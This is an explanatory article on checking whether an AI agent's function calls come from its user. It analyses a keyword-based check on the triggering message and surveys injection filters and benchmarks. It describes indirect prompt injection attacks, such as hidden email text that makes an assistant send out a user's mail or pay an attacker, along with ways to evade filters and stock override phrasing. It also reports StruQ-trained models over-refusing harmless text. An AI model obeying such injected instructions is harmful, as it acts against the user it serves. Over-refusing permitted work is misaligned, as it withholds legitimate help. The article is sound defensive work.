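# Checking the origin of an AI agent's function calls by inspecting its message history

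## Function calls, message history and why origin matters

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with ordinary software and acts through it. The model itself produces only text. To read an email, look up a bank balance or make a payment, it writes a function call (also called a tool call), a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments. A conventional program then carries out the request.

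Agents also read a lot of text written by strangers, such as emails and web pages. If that text includes an instruction, the model sometimes follows it and emits a function call that its user never asked for. An origin check is one defence against this. After the model emits a call and before any program executes it, the check tests whether the call stems from the user or from text that somebody else wrote. The simplest version searches the stored conversation for the message that seems to have prompted the call (the triggering message). It blocks the call if that message looks like a request to analyse content, on the reasoning that a person who asks for a summary has not asked for a payment. The information available to the check depends on how the agent's conversation builds up.

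### The agent loop

The host program is the ordinary code around the model: it builds the model's input, stores the conversation and executes the calls. In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of documentation for developers who build on the Claude models, the arrangement appears as a contract under which the model "never runs anything on its own". One pass of the loop goes like this:

1. The host program sends the model the message history, which is the stored list of everything so far, along with descriptions of the functions that the model may call.
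2. The model returns either a plain answer or one or more function calls.
3. For each call, the host program reads the function's name and arguments, runs the matching code and collects the output.
4. The host program adds the model's call and the output to the history.
5. The host program sends the longer history back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model answers without a function call.

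OpenAI's *Function calling* describes broadly the same flow, with two details that matter when inspecting the history. A single response can contain several calls, and the function descriptions go into the system message, so they also become text in the model's input.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence that tests what caused a call, describes the loop in symbols. At step $t$ the model's context is $H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$, which contains the user's task, all the model's earlier actions, and all the observations (function results) those actions returned. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on this context, $A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$. Executing the calls in $A_t$ yields new observations $O_t$, and adding $A_t$ and $O_t$ to the history gives $H_{t+1}$. An email that the agent opened at step 2 is therefore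 still in its input at step 9. The formula conditions each action on the entire history and has no term for the message that prompted it.

An origin check has to run after the model requests a function call and before the call executes, and developers can insert one there only for functions that their own code runs. Anthropic runs some functions, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and these have usually finished by the time the response reaches the host program. A check in the host program can therefore stop an outgoing email, but it can usually detect a server-run web search only after the search has finished.

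### Role labels

Every message in the history has a role label that shows what kind of text it holds. Suppose Dana, who runs a small shop, has an assistant that can read and send email from her account. She asks it to summarise the latest email from a supplier. When the task is done, the history contains five messages.

| Message | Role label | Content | Who wrote the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | system | Instructions for an email assistant, with descriptions of two functions, `read_email` and `send_email` | The developer |
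| 2 | user | A request to summarise the supplier's newest email | Dana |
| 3 | assistant | A call to `read_email`, with the identifier of that email | The model |
| 4 | tool | The email itself: an invoice for £640, due on the 30th | The supplier |
| 5 | assistant | A short summary of the invoice | The model |

The supplier wrote the words of message 4, but the host program fetched them and attached the label. OpenAI (2024) stated in the first version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, that the application always sets the role and the model never generates it. The document used "user" both for input from end users and as a catch-all for data that a developer wants to supply. A label therefore shows how text came in, but not always who wrote it. For example, if Dana pastes the supplier's email into her request, the supplier's words get the label "user".

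Providers also use different message formats for function results. In OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, the host program returns the result in a message with the role "tool". Under Anthropic's convention, it returns the result in a specially typed block inside a message with the role "user".

Labels also indicate which instructions should take priority. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI ranks five labels from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Function results carry the tool label, so they rank last. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intention that models use these results as information and never follow them as instructions.

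### Indirect prompt injection

Suppose a criminal wrote message 4 under the supplier's name and hid a sentence in it telling the assistant to send Dana's recent correspondence to an outside address. Dana cannot see the sentence because it is white text on a white background, but the model receives it with the rest of the message. Message 5 may then be a call to `send_email` instead of a summary. The function is known, the arguments are well-formed and the login is valid, so these checks give the host program no reason to refuse the call.

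In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or the developer could have written, and the agent reads them while doing the user's task. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the model's input. He et al. assume an attacker who cannot change the user's request, the developer's instructions or the model's weights. The attacker controls only the results of function calls, but can do so at any step and at more than one.

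Criminals already use the method. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that the security company Barracuda analysed phishing emails that carried hidden text for the AI assistant alongside the usual lure for the human reader. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. In one real-world example, hidden text in an invoice email told the assistant to add a fake priority item about changed payment details to its summary, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker. Because this attack works through the summary alone, there is no function call for an origin check to inspect. He and colleagues also place attacks that end in text outside the scope of their defence.

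### Why the problem is structural

The host program stores the history as separate messages, but before each step, software converts the whole list into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. OpenAI's guide to the gpt-oss format shows such a sequence for a question about the weather. It contains the system text, the function descriptions, the question, the model's reasoning, the function call and the returned weather data, with special tokens marking where each message begins and what role it has. The role labels are therefore only tokens in the same sequence. The model learned in training to give them weight, but no separate mechanism makes it do so. Ye and colleagues found that a model's internal sense of who wrote a passage can depend more on the passage's style than on its label.

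In SQL injection, an attack on databases, text that someone types into a web form runs as a database command. Database engines handle commands and data differently, so developers can prevent the attack with parameterised queries, in which the engine never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that developers can't enforce this separation in a language model, because the model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

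Training has nonetheless made the attack much harder. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of indirect injection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases on a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded in 16.5% of cases against Muse Spark, the most robust model from any other company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against browser agents built on Opus 5 across 129 test scenarios. Anthropic has since reported that a later model, Mythos 5.1, was its most robust to date on the external benchmark.

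However, an attacker can send many emails. If the single-attempt success rate of 0.2% held for ordinary mail, someone who planted an instruction in 10,000 inboxes could expect about 20 successes. This is a rough guess, since real attacks will differ from the benchmark's, but it explains why developers still want a check outside the model for calls that move money or send data.

### The confused deputy

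Security engineers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write files in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own permission to write in that directory, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

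A confused deputy is a program with legitimate powers that an outsider tricks into using them for the outsider's ends. Dana's assistant is a confused deputy because it holds her mail login, and the criminal, who has no login, can use hers by writing to her. The resulting function call contains only a name and some arguments, so it doesn't record whose request it serves.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences between agents and Hardy's case. An agent's decision comes from a model whose output varies with its prompt and with chance. Authority passes along a chain of people, programs and subsidiary agents. The attacker's request arrives as prose inside a document or function result, with no explicit request to the system that a guard could watch for. In the paper's example, a user authorises one agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and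 an email there asks for a further action, such as a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without passing on the restriction to reading. The finance agent's call carries a valid credential, which the service at the end of the chain can verify, but the service cannot detect that the request came from an email.

Hardy's solution was to rebuild the system around capabilities, which are references that identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. The compiler would then use the user's reference for the user's output and its own for the statistics. David C doubts that a comparable fix exists inside a language model, which he calls "inherently confusable". He advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead.

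### Source, influence and authority

Saying that a call "stems from the user" can be a claim about source (who wrote the text the model read), influence (what shaped the call) or authority (what the user permitted). *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an ordinary bank transfer. A user asks an agent to send money to Alice but does not give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking function and makes the transfer.

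The number came from the bank's records, and it decisively influenced the call, since the agent could not have made the transfer without it. Neither fact counts against the transfer, because the user chose Alice and the lookup supplied a detail needed to carry out that choice. Now suppose the text returned by the function redirects the money to Mallory, the customary name for an attacker in security examples.

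| Case | Source of the account number | What shaped the call | Did the user permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user types in Alice's number | The user | The user's request | Yes |
| The agent looks up Alice's number | A function result | The request and the function result | Yes |
| The function result redirects the money to Mallory | A function result | The request and the function result | No |

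The last two rows differ only in the final column. Ahad and colleagues built 24 matched sets of cases on this pattern, and their measurements are covered later with the tests of what caused a call. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of methods for recording what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between what influences a decision and what justifies it. They give the example of a false entry in an agent's memory, which can cause an action without justifying it.

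Authority is often the hardest of these to establish, because users let content supply details or even decisions. He et al. give the example of a user who tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. The attacker can add items to the list without having to trick the agent, and He et al. exclude such total delegation from what their defence tries to prevent. Partial delegation is more common and less clear-cut. If a user tells an agent to read a web page and email one colleague if it is in English and another if it is not, the page's language legitimately determines which colleague gets the email, but nothing on the page should determine whether a third person gets one.

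The simplest precaution against all this is to limit which functions an agent has. An assistant with `read_email` but no `send_email` cannot mail out Dana's correspondence, whatever its model reads. David C favours a strict form of this rule, taken from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes a party's text, its privileges drop to those of that party. This is difficult when the task itself needs the powerful function. He and his colleagues distinguish attacks that require an extra function, such as a payment in the middle of a summary, from attacks that only alter the arguments of a function the task already uses, such as inserting the attacker's wording into a published summary. Withholding functions cannot prevent the second kind, and it also stops the assistant from sending replies Dana wants. An origin check is meant to fill that gap by leaving `send_email`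 available and assessing each call separately, so that the assistant can send the reply Dana asked for but not a message requested in a stranger's email.

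## How a check on the triggering message works

The simplest origin check tests one message from the history against a marker and a short list of words. Products differ in the details, so the pseudocode below reconstructs the general scheme. The developer supplies three settings. `GUARDED` lists the functions to protect, here `send_email` and `make_payment`, a new function of Dana's assistant. `MARKER` is a marker string, which the host program places around untrusted content to label it. `KEYWORDS` holds words that suggest a request to analyse content, such as "summarise", "analyse", "review" and "read".

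```
 1  check(call, history):
 2      if call.name is not in GUARDED:
 3          return ALLOW
 4      trigger = none
 5      for message in history, newest first:
 6          if message.role is "user":
 7              trigger = message.text
 8              stop the loop
 9      if trigger is none:
10          return BLOCK
11      if trigger contains MARKER:
12          return BLOCK
13      if trigger contains any word in KEYWORDS:
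14          return BLOCK
15      return ALLOW
```

| Step | Lines | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the call | 1–3 | The proposed call and the stored history | ALLOW for an unguarded function; otherwise the check continues |
| Find the triggering message | 4–10 | The history with its role labels | The text of the newest user message, or BLOCK if there is none |
| Look for a marker | 11–12 | That text and the marker string | BLOCK if the text contains the marker |
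| Look for keywords | 13–14 | That text and the word list | BLOCK if the text contains a listed word |
| Default | 15 | Nothing new | ALLOW |

The host program runs the function if the check returns ALLOW. If the check returns BLOCK, the program skips the function and sends the model a refusal in place of the result.

The check uses the call's name once, in line 2, and never uses its arguments, so after a given user message every guarded call gets the same verdict, whoever the recipient is. Line 2 makes the scheme usable. Without it, the check would block `read_email` when Dana asks for a summary, and that call fetches the email she wants summarised.

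The file *scanner.rs* in aster, a Rust package for agents, has much the same structure as the pseudocode. It takes a proposed call and the message history, walks back from the newest message and collects up to ten with the role "user". A classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to be an attack, then rates each one. The code also scores the text of the call, and reports the call as malicious if the highest score reaches a threshold, 0.8 by default. Unlike the pseudocode, which looks for signs of an innocent request that would not need the call, aster looks for signs of an attack.

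### Four conversations

In the earlier attack on Dana's request for a summary, hidden text in the supplier's email asks for her correspondence. The model first calls `read_email`, which line 3 allows because the function is not in `GUARDED`. The model then follows the hidden text and calls `send_email`. The loop skips the email and the model's own call and stops at Dana's request, which contains "summarise", so line 14 correctly blocks the call. The email has no effect on this decision, so the check would block the call however the attacker phrased the hidden text.

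*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) applies the same intuition, that a summary needs no further call, in a different test. It gives the fetched text to a model and checks whether the model makes a function call. If it does, the defence either rejects the text or has the model remove the parts that triggered the call. The test needs at least one more model call, but it does not depend on how the user worded the request.

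Now Dana writes "Read this invoice and pay it". The model reads the email and calls `make_payment`. The loop stops at her request, which contains "read", and line 14 blocks the payment. This is a false block, because Dana asked for the payment and relied on the invoice only for the amount. The check runs through the same lines as it did for the attack on the summary because it has no test for "and pay it". If she had written "Pay the supplier's latest invoice", the check would have allowed the payment, even if a criminal had changed the account number on the invoice.

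In another conversation, the supplier's email again contains hidden instructions, but the model makes no guarded call while summarising. It gives Dana the summary and offers to archive the email, and she answers "Yes, thanks". The email is still in the model's input, and the model now tries to send her correspondence to the attacker. The loop stops at "Yes, thanks", which contains neither a marker nor a keyword, so line 15 allows the call.

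The last case does not require a delay. Dana copies a customer's message from a chat app and asks the assistant to reply that Thursday works. The end of the pasted text asks for her price list to be sent to a second address. The host program marks only content that it fetches, so the pasted text arrives unmarked, with the label "user". The model sends the reply Dana wanted and also the price list, and the check allows both emails. If the customer had happened to write "please review", the check would have blocked both.

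### Design choices

Line 6 accepts only user messages. A stricter check could take the newest message of any kind and block every guarded call that directly follows a function result. That would stop the attack on the summary without a word list, but it would also stop the ordinary transfer to Alice, where the agent looks up her account number just before paying. Developers can end up with a version of this stricter check by accident if function results arrive inside user messages, as they do under Anthropic's convention, because line 6 would then select the email instead of Dana's request. To avoid this, the loop has to skip messages that hold only function results. aster deals with part of the problem by extracting only the text blocks from each message.

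The check can also test several user messages. The limit in aster is ten, and OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, which asks a language model whether each call fits the user's goal, also includes ten turns by default. With ten messages, the keyword test would block the call after "Yes, thanks", because the request for a summary would be among them. It would also block every guarded call until that request was no longer among the last ten. If each user message had an independent 10% chance of containing a keyword, about 65% of ten-message windows would contain at least one.

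*LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, describes a defence that keeps a record for the whole session instead. Once untrusted content has tainted the session, any call that can move data, including a web request or a message, requires review. This covers delayed calls no matter how many messages later they come, but it requires more reviews.

The pseudocode runs once per call, but its verdict for guarded functions cannot change until the next user message, so a developer could compute it once when each message arrives. Running the check at every call helps only if the check uses the call itself. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the model requests both a weather lookup and a wire transfer. The check in this example flags the transfer because it has nothing to do with the weather, whereas the pseudocode never compares a call with the user's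 request.

A check that runs once per turn also has to finish before the model acts. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent toolkit, distinguishes input guardrails, which run on the user's initial message, from tool guardrails, which run at every call to the function they protect. Input guardrails start alongside the model by default, so a function may run before the check has finished, though developers can change this setting. Tool guardrails avoid this problem for functions the developer defines, but they do not cover hosted functions or the toolkit's built-in shell and computer tools.

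Someone also has to decide which functions belong in `GUARDED`. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a defence that restricts where a call's arguments may come from, classes a function as state-changing if it alters anything outside the agent's context or sends data out of it. All other functions are read-only and always pass, so harmless extra steps aren't blocked. OpenAI's check is stricter. In an example from its documentation, a user wants to schedule a meeting and the agent also retrieves the user's bank accounts. OpenAI counts that call as misaligned even though it changes nothing. A keyword check can't easily do the same, because a list that blocked unneeded reads would also block the reads that a summary needs.

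There may be no user message, such as when a program starts the agent on a schedule. Line 10 blocks the call in that case. In aster, the scan of the conversation doesn't block it, because the scan returns a confidence of 0 when there are no user messages, when there is no classifier, or when the classifier call fails. The pattern search on the call itself still runs.

More often there is a user message and it shows no sign of content analysis, so line 15 allows the call, treating a lack of evidence as permission. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks calls against formally verified rules, instead requires a positive permit for each call and treats missing data as an error that prevents approval. How much this hinders legitimate tasks depends on how many permits the agent holds. In one test, agents could read a customer's records but had no permission to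 change anything. The success rate of indirect injections fell from 22.3% to 3.8%, while completion of legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where the legitimate tasks required no changes, completion stayed the same.

A developer could move the pseudocode in this direction by allowing a call only when the user's message contains a word that asks for it, such as "pay" or "send". The check would then allow a call after "Read this invoice and pay it" but block one after "Yes, thanks", even when Dana was accepting the assistant's offer to send a reply she wanted.

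### After a block

The agent loop continues after a call is blocked. The model receives a refusal and picks its next step, which may be the same call again. *MENTOR* (2026) describes agents that repeat a blocked call, or try other blocked calls, until they run out of budget. Its remedy is to suggest to the agent a specific call that the rules would allow.

Sankar and colleagues measured how much the refusal's wording matters by running five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks. They compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and added a hint. With the hint, the number of actions that agents recovered after a refusal rose from 34 to 48. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, compared with 72.7% with no guard. The largest model did worse with the hint, and each task ran only once per condition, so the gain in task success may partly be chance.

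In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the feedback on a blocked email explains that untrusted input influenced an action that would send out sensitive data, and advises against emailing external addresses. The agent can then change course, but an explanation can also leak information. Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering* that a refusal can reveal that a protected record exists, and a manipulated agent can pass that fact on in a later call that looks harmless.

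Asking the user creates a further problem for a check on the triggering message. If the refusal leads the model to ask Dana whether to go ahead and she types "yes", her reply becomes the new triggering message, and the check allows the call. This is the right result if the model's question included the recipient and the contents, but if the question was vague, Dana has approved the call without seeing those details.

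An approval step in the host program is safer because it can show her the actual call. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the run pauses, the application approves or rejects the pending call, and the same run resumes without a new user message. The AI agent goose has a similar pause, described in its *Prompt Injection Detection* documentation, with buttons to allow the call once or deny it. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the agent gets corrective feedback and a limited number of retries, after which the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

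Asking the user to confirm a call can recover much of the lost utility. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) reports 46.7% success on legitimate tasks without confirmation and 93.3% with it. The figures do not directly apply to a keyword check, because the paper's system compares a call's arguments with the user's intent and its main benchmark is synthetic. They do suggest that asking for confirmation would suit a request like "Read this invoice and pay it" much better than blocking the call.

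### The assumptions underneath

The check depends on five assumptions, and each of the failures above breaks at least one of them.

1. Wording reveals the task. Line 13 treats "read" as a sign that Dana wants information and nothing else. Her invoice request breaks this, and so would a request for a summary that used none of the listed words.

2. Markers reveal untrusted text. Line 11 works only if the host program marks everything that a stranger wrote and a stranger cannot forge or disrupt the marks. The pasted message breaks the first condition. Marker text can also interfere with the keyword test. An agent project by bug-ops wraps external content in a warning that tells the model to treat it as "INFORMATION TO ANALYZE". If that wrapper ended up inside a user message, a keyword list containing "analyze" would match the warning itself.

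3. Role labels reveal the writer. Line 6 takes "user" to mean Dana, although the customer wrote part of her message. Microsoft, in its guidance for agent developers, classes user, assistant and tool messages all as untrusted, and warns that add-ons that supply history can insert messages with any role. The history may even come from outside the application. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* warns that its Python toolkit runs a function directly, with no model call in between, if the last message it receives already contains a function call. A check that runs only on the model's output would miss that call.

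4. The nearest message is the cause. Lines 5 to 8 stop at the newest user message, but the model draws each action from the whole history. "Yes, thanks" came last, and the call came from an email that the agent had read a turn earlier.

5. Influence equals authority. The check finds a message that probably influenced the call and lets the character of that message settle what the user permitted. If it looks like an ordinary request, every guarded call passes, to any recipient. If it looks like a request for analysis, none does, even when Dana asked for the action in the same sentence. Better information about origin does not close this gap. Ma and colleagues give the example of a cryptographically signed advertisement, whose origin is certain but which the user never asked for.

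### Why developers still choose it

The check takes very little time. By comparison, OpenAI gives a median of about 1.5 seconds for its model-based check with the default model, so eight calls checked one after another would add about 12 seconds to a task. Chinaei's monitor, which searches a graph of earlier calls, evaluates its rules in under a millisecond, and the pseudocode does less work than that. Published tools often start with the faster method too. goose matches patterns by default and offers a model as an option, as does the injection detector from Pydantic, which makes tools for Python developers.

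The check is also easy to install. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run a developer's script before each call and give it the path to the conversation file, so the script can find the triggering message. Anthropic shows a short script that blocks any shell command containing a particular deletion instruction. The script's output determines whether the call goes ahead and what feedback Claude and the user see.

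A person can audit the whole rule. The same history always gives the same verdict, and a developer can trace each block to one line and one word. Scores are harder to interpret. goose pauses calls whose score exceeds a threshold, so a higher threshold should mean fewer pauses, yet its documentation describes high thresholds as stricter and recommends them for high-security settings. Missed attacks are much harder to audit than blocks, because the log shows the same ALLOW for an injected call that passes as for a legitimate one. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announces a competing design, similarly criticises the two defences it considers most common, a defensive system prompt and a hand-written allowlist, for failing silently.

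The check reliably stops one crude case, in which an agent obeys a stranger's email while the user is waiting for a summary, provided that the user's request contains a listed word. It is stronger here than filters that scan the email for suspicious phrases, because an attacker can reword the instruction until it passes those filters, while the check ignores the email.

Some developers might therefore use it as a first layer and send doubtful calls to a slower judge. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a fast classifier labels each call as allowed, blocked or ambiguous, and only ambiguous calls go on to further layers, the last of which is a language model. The obvious way to add a second layer to the triggering-message check is to send every blocked call to a person or a second model. That would get Dana's invoice payment approved, but it wouldn't catch the calls after "Yes, thanks" or the pasted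 message, because the check allows those calls and no later layer would examine them.

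## Recognising content analysis by keywords

A check on the triggering message has to decide from ordinary language whether the user wants information or wants something done. A word list does this by comparing strings. Developers also run word lists over the emails and web pages that an agent reads, to find text that looks like an attack. Dana writes her own request, but an attacker who writes an email can choose words that are not on the list.

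### Matching words in a request

The crudest test looks for a listed string anywhere in the message. A list with "read" on it then matches "already", "thread" and "spreadsheet". Regular expressions, which are patterns that describe a set of strings, avoid this. The following pattern matches whole words only and covers several forms of one verb:

```
\bsummar(y|ies|i[sz]e[sd]?|i[sz]ing)\b
```

Here `\b` marks the edge of a word, the vertical bars separate alternatives, `[sz]` matches either letter, and the question mark makes the item before it optional. The pattern matches "summary", "summarize" and "summarising". It doesn't match "What does this email say?" or "Give me the gist", which ask for the same thing.

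Keyword patterns miss even more requests in other languages. The German request "Fass die Mail zusammen" splits the verb for "summarise" in two and puts "die Mail" between the parts. Chinese and Japanese do not separate words with spaces, so a pattern that relies on word boundaries usually fails. A developer can add a pattern for each case, but people will keep finding new ways to ask.

The table applies the list from the pseudocode ("summarise", "analyse", "review" and "read", as whole words) to five messages that Dana might send.

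| Dana's message | Listed word | Verdict on `send_email` | What she asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What does the supplier want?" | None | ALLOW | Information |
| "Fass die Mail zusammen" | None | ALLOW | Information |
| "Send Priya the review I wrote" | review | BLOCK | An email to Priya |
| "No need to review it, just send it to Priya" | review | BLOCK | An email to Priya |
| "Read this and tell Tom if Thursday has changed" | read | BLOCK | An email to Tom, depending on the content |

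An injected call would pass after either of the first two messages. A longer word list would fix those rows, but every added word would also create more cases like the last three. No word list can handle the message about Thursday, because it mixes analysis with action, as "Read this invoice and pay it" did. People often ask an agent to read something because they want to act on it.

A keyword test misreads "No need to review it" because it ignores negation. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) shows how misleading such tests can be, using a mistake in its own first version. An agent with a file-deletion function received a memory record that falsely claimed authority and told it to delete files. An extra instruction asked the model to analyse the record first, and a flag based on ten phrases scored whether the response had detected the forgery. For GPT-4.1-mini,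 the flag fired in 148 of 150 responses and the model issued the deletion in 149. Leong first took this to mean that the model recognised the forgery and obeyed it anyway.

For the revised version of October 2026, Leong repeated the experiment and kept every response in full. The flag fired in all 150. Two other models, which judged the responses without knowing the scores, agreed that none treated the claim as fabricated. In 149 responses, the flagged phrases came with a denial, such as a remark that nothing suggested fabrication. The model was largely echoing the instruction, which contained two of the ten phrases. Leong has withdrawn the first interpretation. The flag also missed cases of distrust. For OpenAI's o3, it fired in 57 responses, while both judges found that the model distrusted the record in 124. No human audited the judges, so the exact counts are uncertain, but borderline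 cases could not explain a gap between 150 and zero.

### Word lists for hostile content

The simplest lists of attack phrases work like the test on Dana's request. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), which measures filters for contract review, uses as its baseline a filter that flags a passage if it matches any of five patterns.

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a much larger rule engine for systems that connect models to outside tools through that protocol. The engine first undoes common disguises by converting look-alike characters to ordinary letters and decoding text in formats such as Base64. It then applies 93 regular expressions in seven categories, including data theft and tool misuse, and counts 50 further terms towards a score. Finally, it discounts weak signals if the text contains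 words typical of ordinary work, such as "debug", "fix" or "explain".

This discount shows that a word determines little by itself. "Explain" would count against a call in a check on the triggering message, but it counts in the text's favour in the rule engine. An attacker who knows the rule can also add the reassuring word. Even the inventory of rules may not describe what runs. The full pipeline in the evaluation uses a different rule module, which has the same interface as the engine with the 93 patterns but produces different outputs.

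Text flagged by a list of attack phrases is usually an attack, but such lists tend to miss most attacks. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), 75 hand-written patterns reached a precision of 99.2%, so almost everything they flagged was an attack. Their recall, the share of attacks they caught, was only 14.1%, against about 96% for a trained classifier. In *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, keyword rules had a precision of 1.0 on the main test set but a recall of 3.5%, missing about 2,000 of 2,070 attacks.

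Attackers can easily evade a keyword filter. *RIPA* (2026) tests attacks on robots controlled by a language model. One command got past the filter by using a synonym that was not on the list. A deliberately misspelled variant also passed, but the attack failed because the model ignored the garbled instruction.

A filter built on a language model handles synonyms and translation better than a word list does. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (2026) tested models that grade search results by hiding instructions in several languages in the text they graded. PromptArmor, a filter built on a language model, removed such instructions regardless of language and brought grading errors close to their normal level, although some injections still got through. But He and colleagues report an injection that got past PromptArmor by reading like a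 company policy, with none of the usual override phrases and the theft of data described as a routine step in a workflow. Catching it requires knowing that the user's company has no such policy, and neither a word list nor a language model can determine that from the text alone.

### When attacks are rare

How much damage these errors do depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 guarded calls in a month, 20 of them caused by injected text, and a check catches 90% of the injected calls but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These numbers are invented and generous to a keyword check.

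| | Injected calls | Legitimate calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 18 | 499 | 517 |
| Allowed | 2 | 9,481 | 9,483 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Of the 517 blocks, 18 are right, which is about 3.5%. In symbols, with $\pi$ for the share of calls that are injected, $r$ for the share of those that the check catches and $f$ for the share of legitimate calls that it flags:

$$P(\text{injected} \mid \text{blocked}) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.002 \times 0.9}{0.002 \times 0.9 + 0.998 \times 0.05} \approx 0.035$$

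Catching all 20 attacks would raise the share of correct blocks only to 3.9%, because there are far more legitimate calls to block by mistake. For half of the blocks to be correct, the check could flag no more than 18 of the 9,980 legitimate calls, or about 0.18%. A person reviewing blocked calls would see one real attack in every 29, and would probably soon approve them out of habit.

The same check would have high precision on a test set that is half attacks. With 5,000 attacks and 5,000 legitimate calls, it would correctly block 4,500 attacks and wrongly block 250 legitimate calls, so 94.7% of its blocks would be right. Attacks make up 53% of Shire and Kim's main test set, so precision measured there would not carry over to an ordinary inbox.

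Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is no better a guide. A check that never blocked anything would be right on 99.8% of the 10,000 calls, against 95.0% for the check in the table. The same problem arises in the data used in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), which come from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people attacked an email assistant. The full attack succeeded in 0.814% of submissions in the first phase and 0.337% in the second, so a detector for successful attacks could be over 99% accurate by labelling every submission unsuccessful.

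A keyword check repeatedly blocks the same people by mistake, whereas the calculation assumes that false blocks are random. Someone in accounts who writes "review and pay" every morning would have every payment blocked, while a colleague who writes "pay" would never be blocked.

### Trigger words in harmless text

Many trained classifiers, though meant to replace word lists, have learned something close to one. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) measures this with a test set called NotInject. Li and Liu compared how often words occur in known attacks and in ordinary prompts, and kept the words that were unusually common in attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise then pruned the list. A model wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these trigger words, and people checked the results. For example, a filter from the company Protect AI gave most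 of its attention to "ignore" in a harmless question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning in one's code, and classed the question as an attack. All four open-source filters that Li and Liu tested got fewer than 60% of the harmless sentences right, where guessing would get 50%.

To remedy this, they fed the classifier every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so each word it flagged revealed a bias. They then generated 1,000 harmless texts from combinations of those words and added them to the training data. The resulting filter averaged more than 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary prompts and NotInject.

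In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing the trigger words from the 113 NotInject sentences that contain three of them. The table shows how often each filter wrongly flagged harmless text.

| Filter | Ordinary prompts | With three trigger words | Trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
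| Protect AI | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Removing the words is a fairer comparison than using ordinary prompts, which come from different collections. It confirms the bias for PromptGuard 2 and Protect AI. Most of Lakera Guard's false alarms remained after the words were removed, so something else about these sentences must have caused them. Li and Liu found in 2024 that Lakera Guard did well on NotInject as a whole, but the later test used only the hardest third of the set, and the commercial service may have changed since then.

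Training the agent's own model to resist injections can produce the same shortcut. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested two such methods on 61 harmless samples with trigger words. Models trained with StruQ refused 70–71% of them, including documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. Models trained with SecAlign refused only 3.3–6.7% of the everyday samples but 45–65% of the samples that also mentioned security. SecAlign had apparently taught the models to react to a combination of words, rather than to single words as StruQ had.

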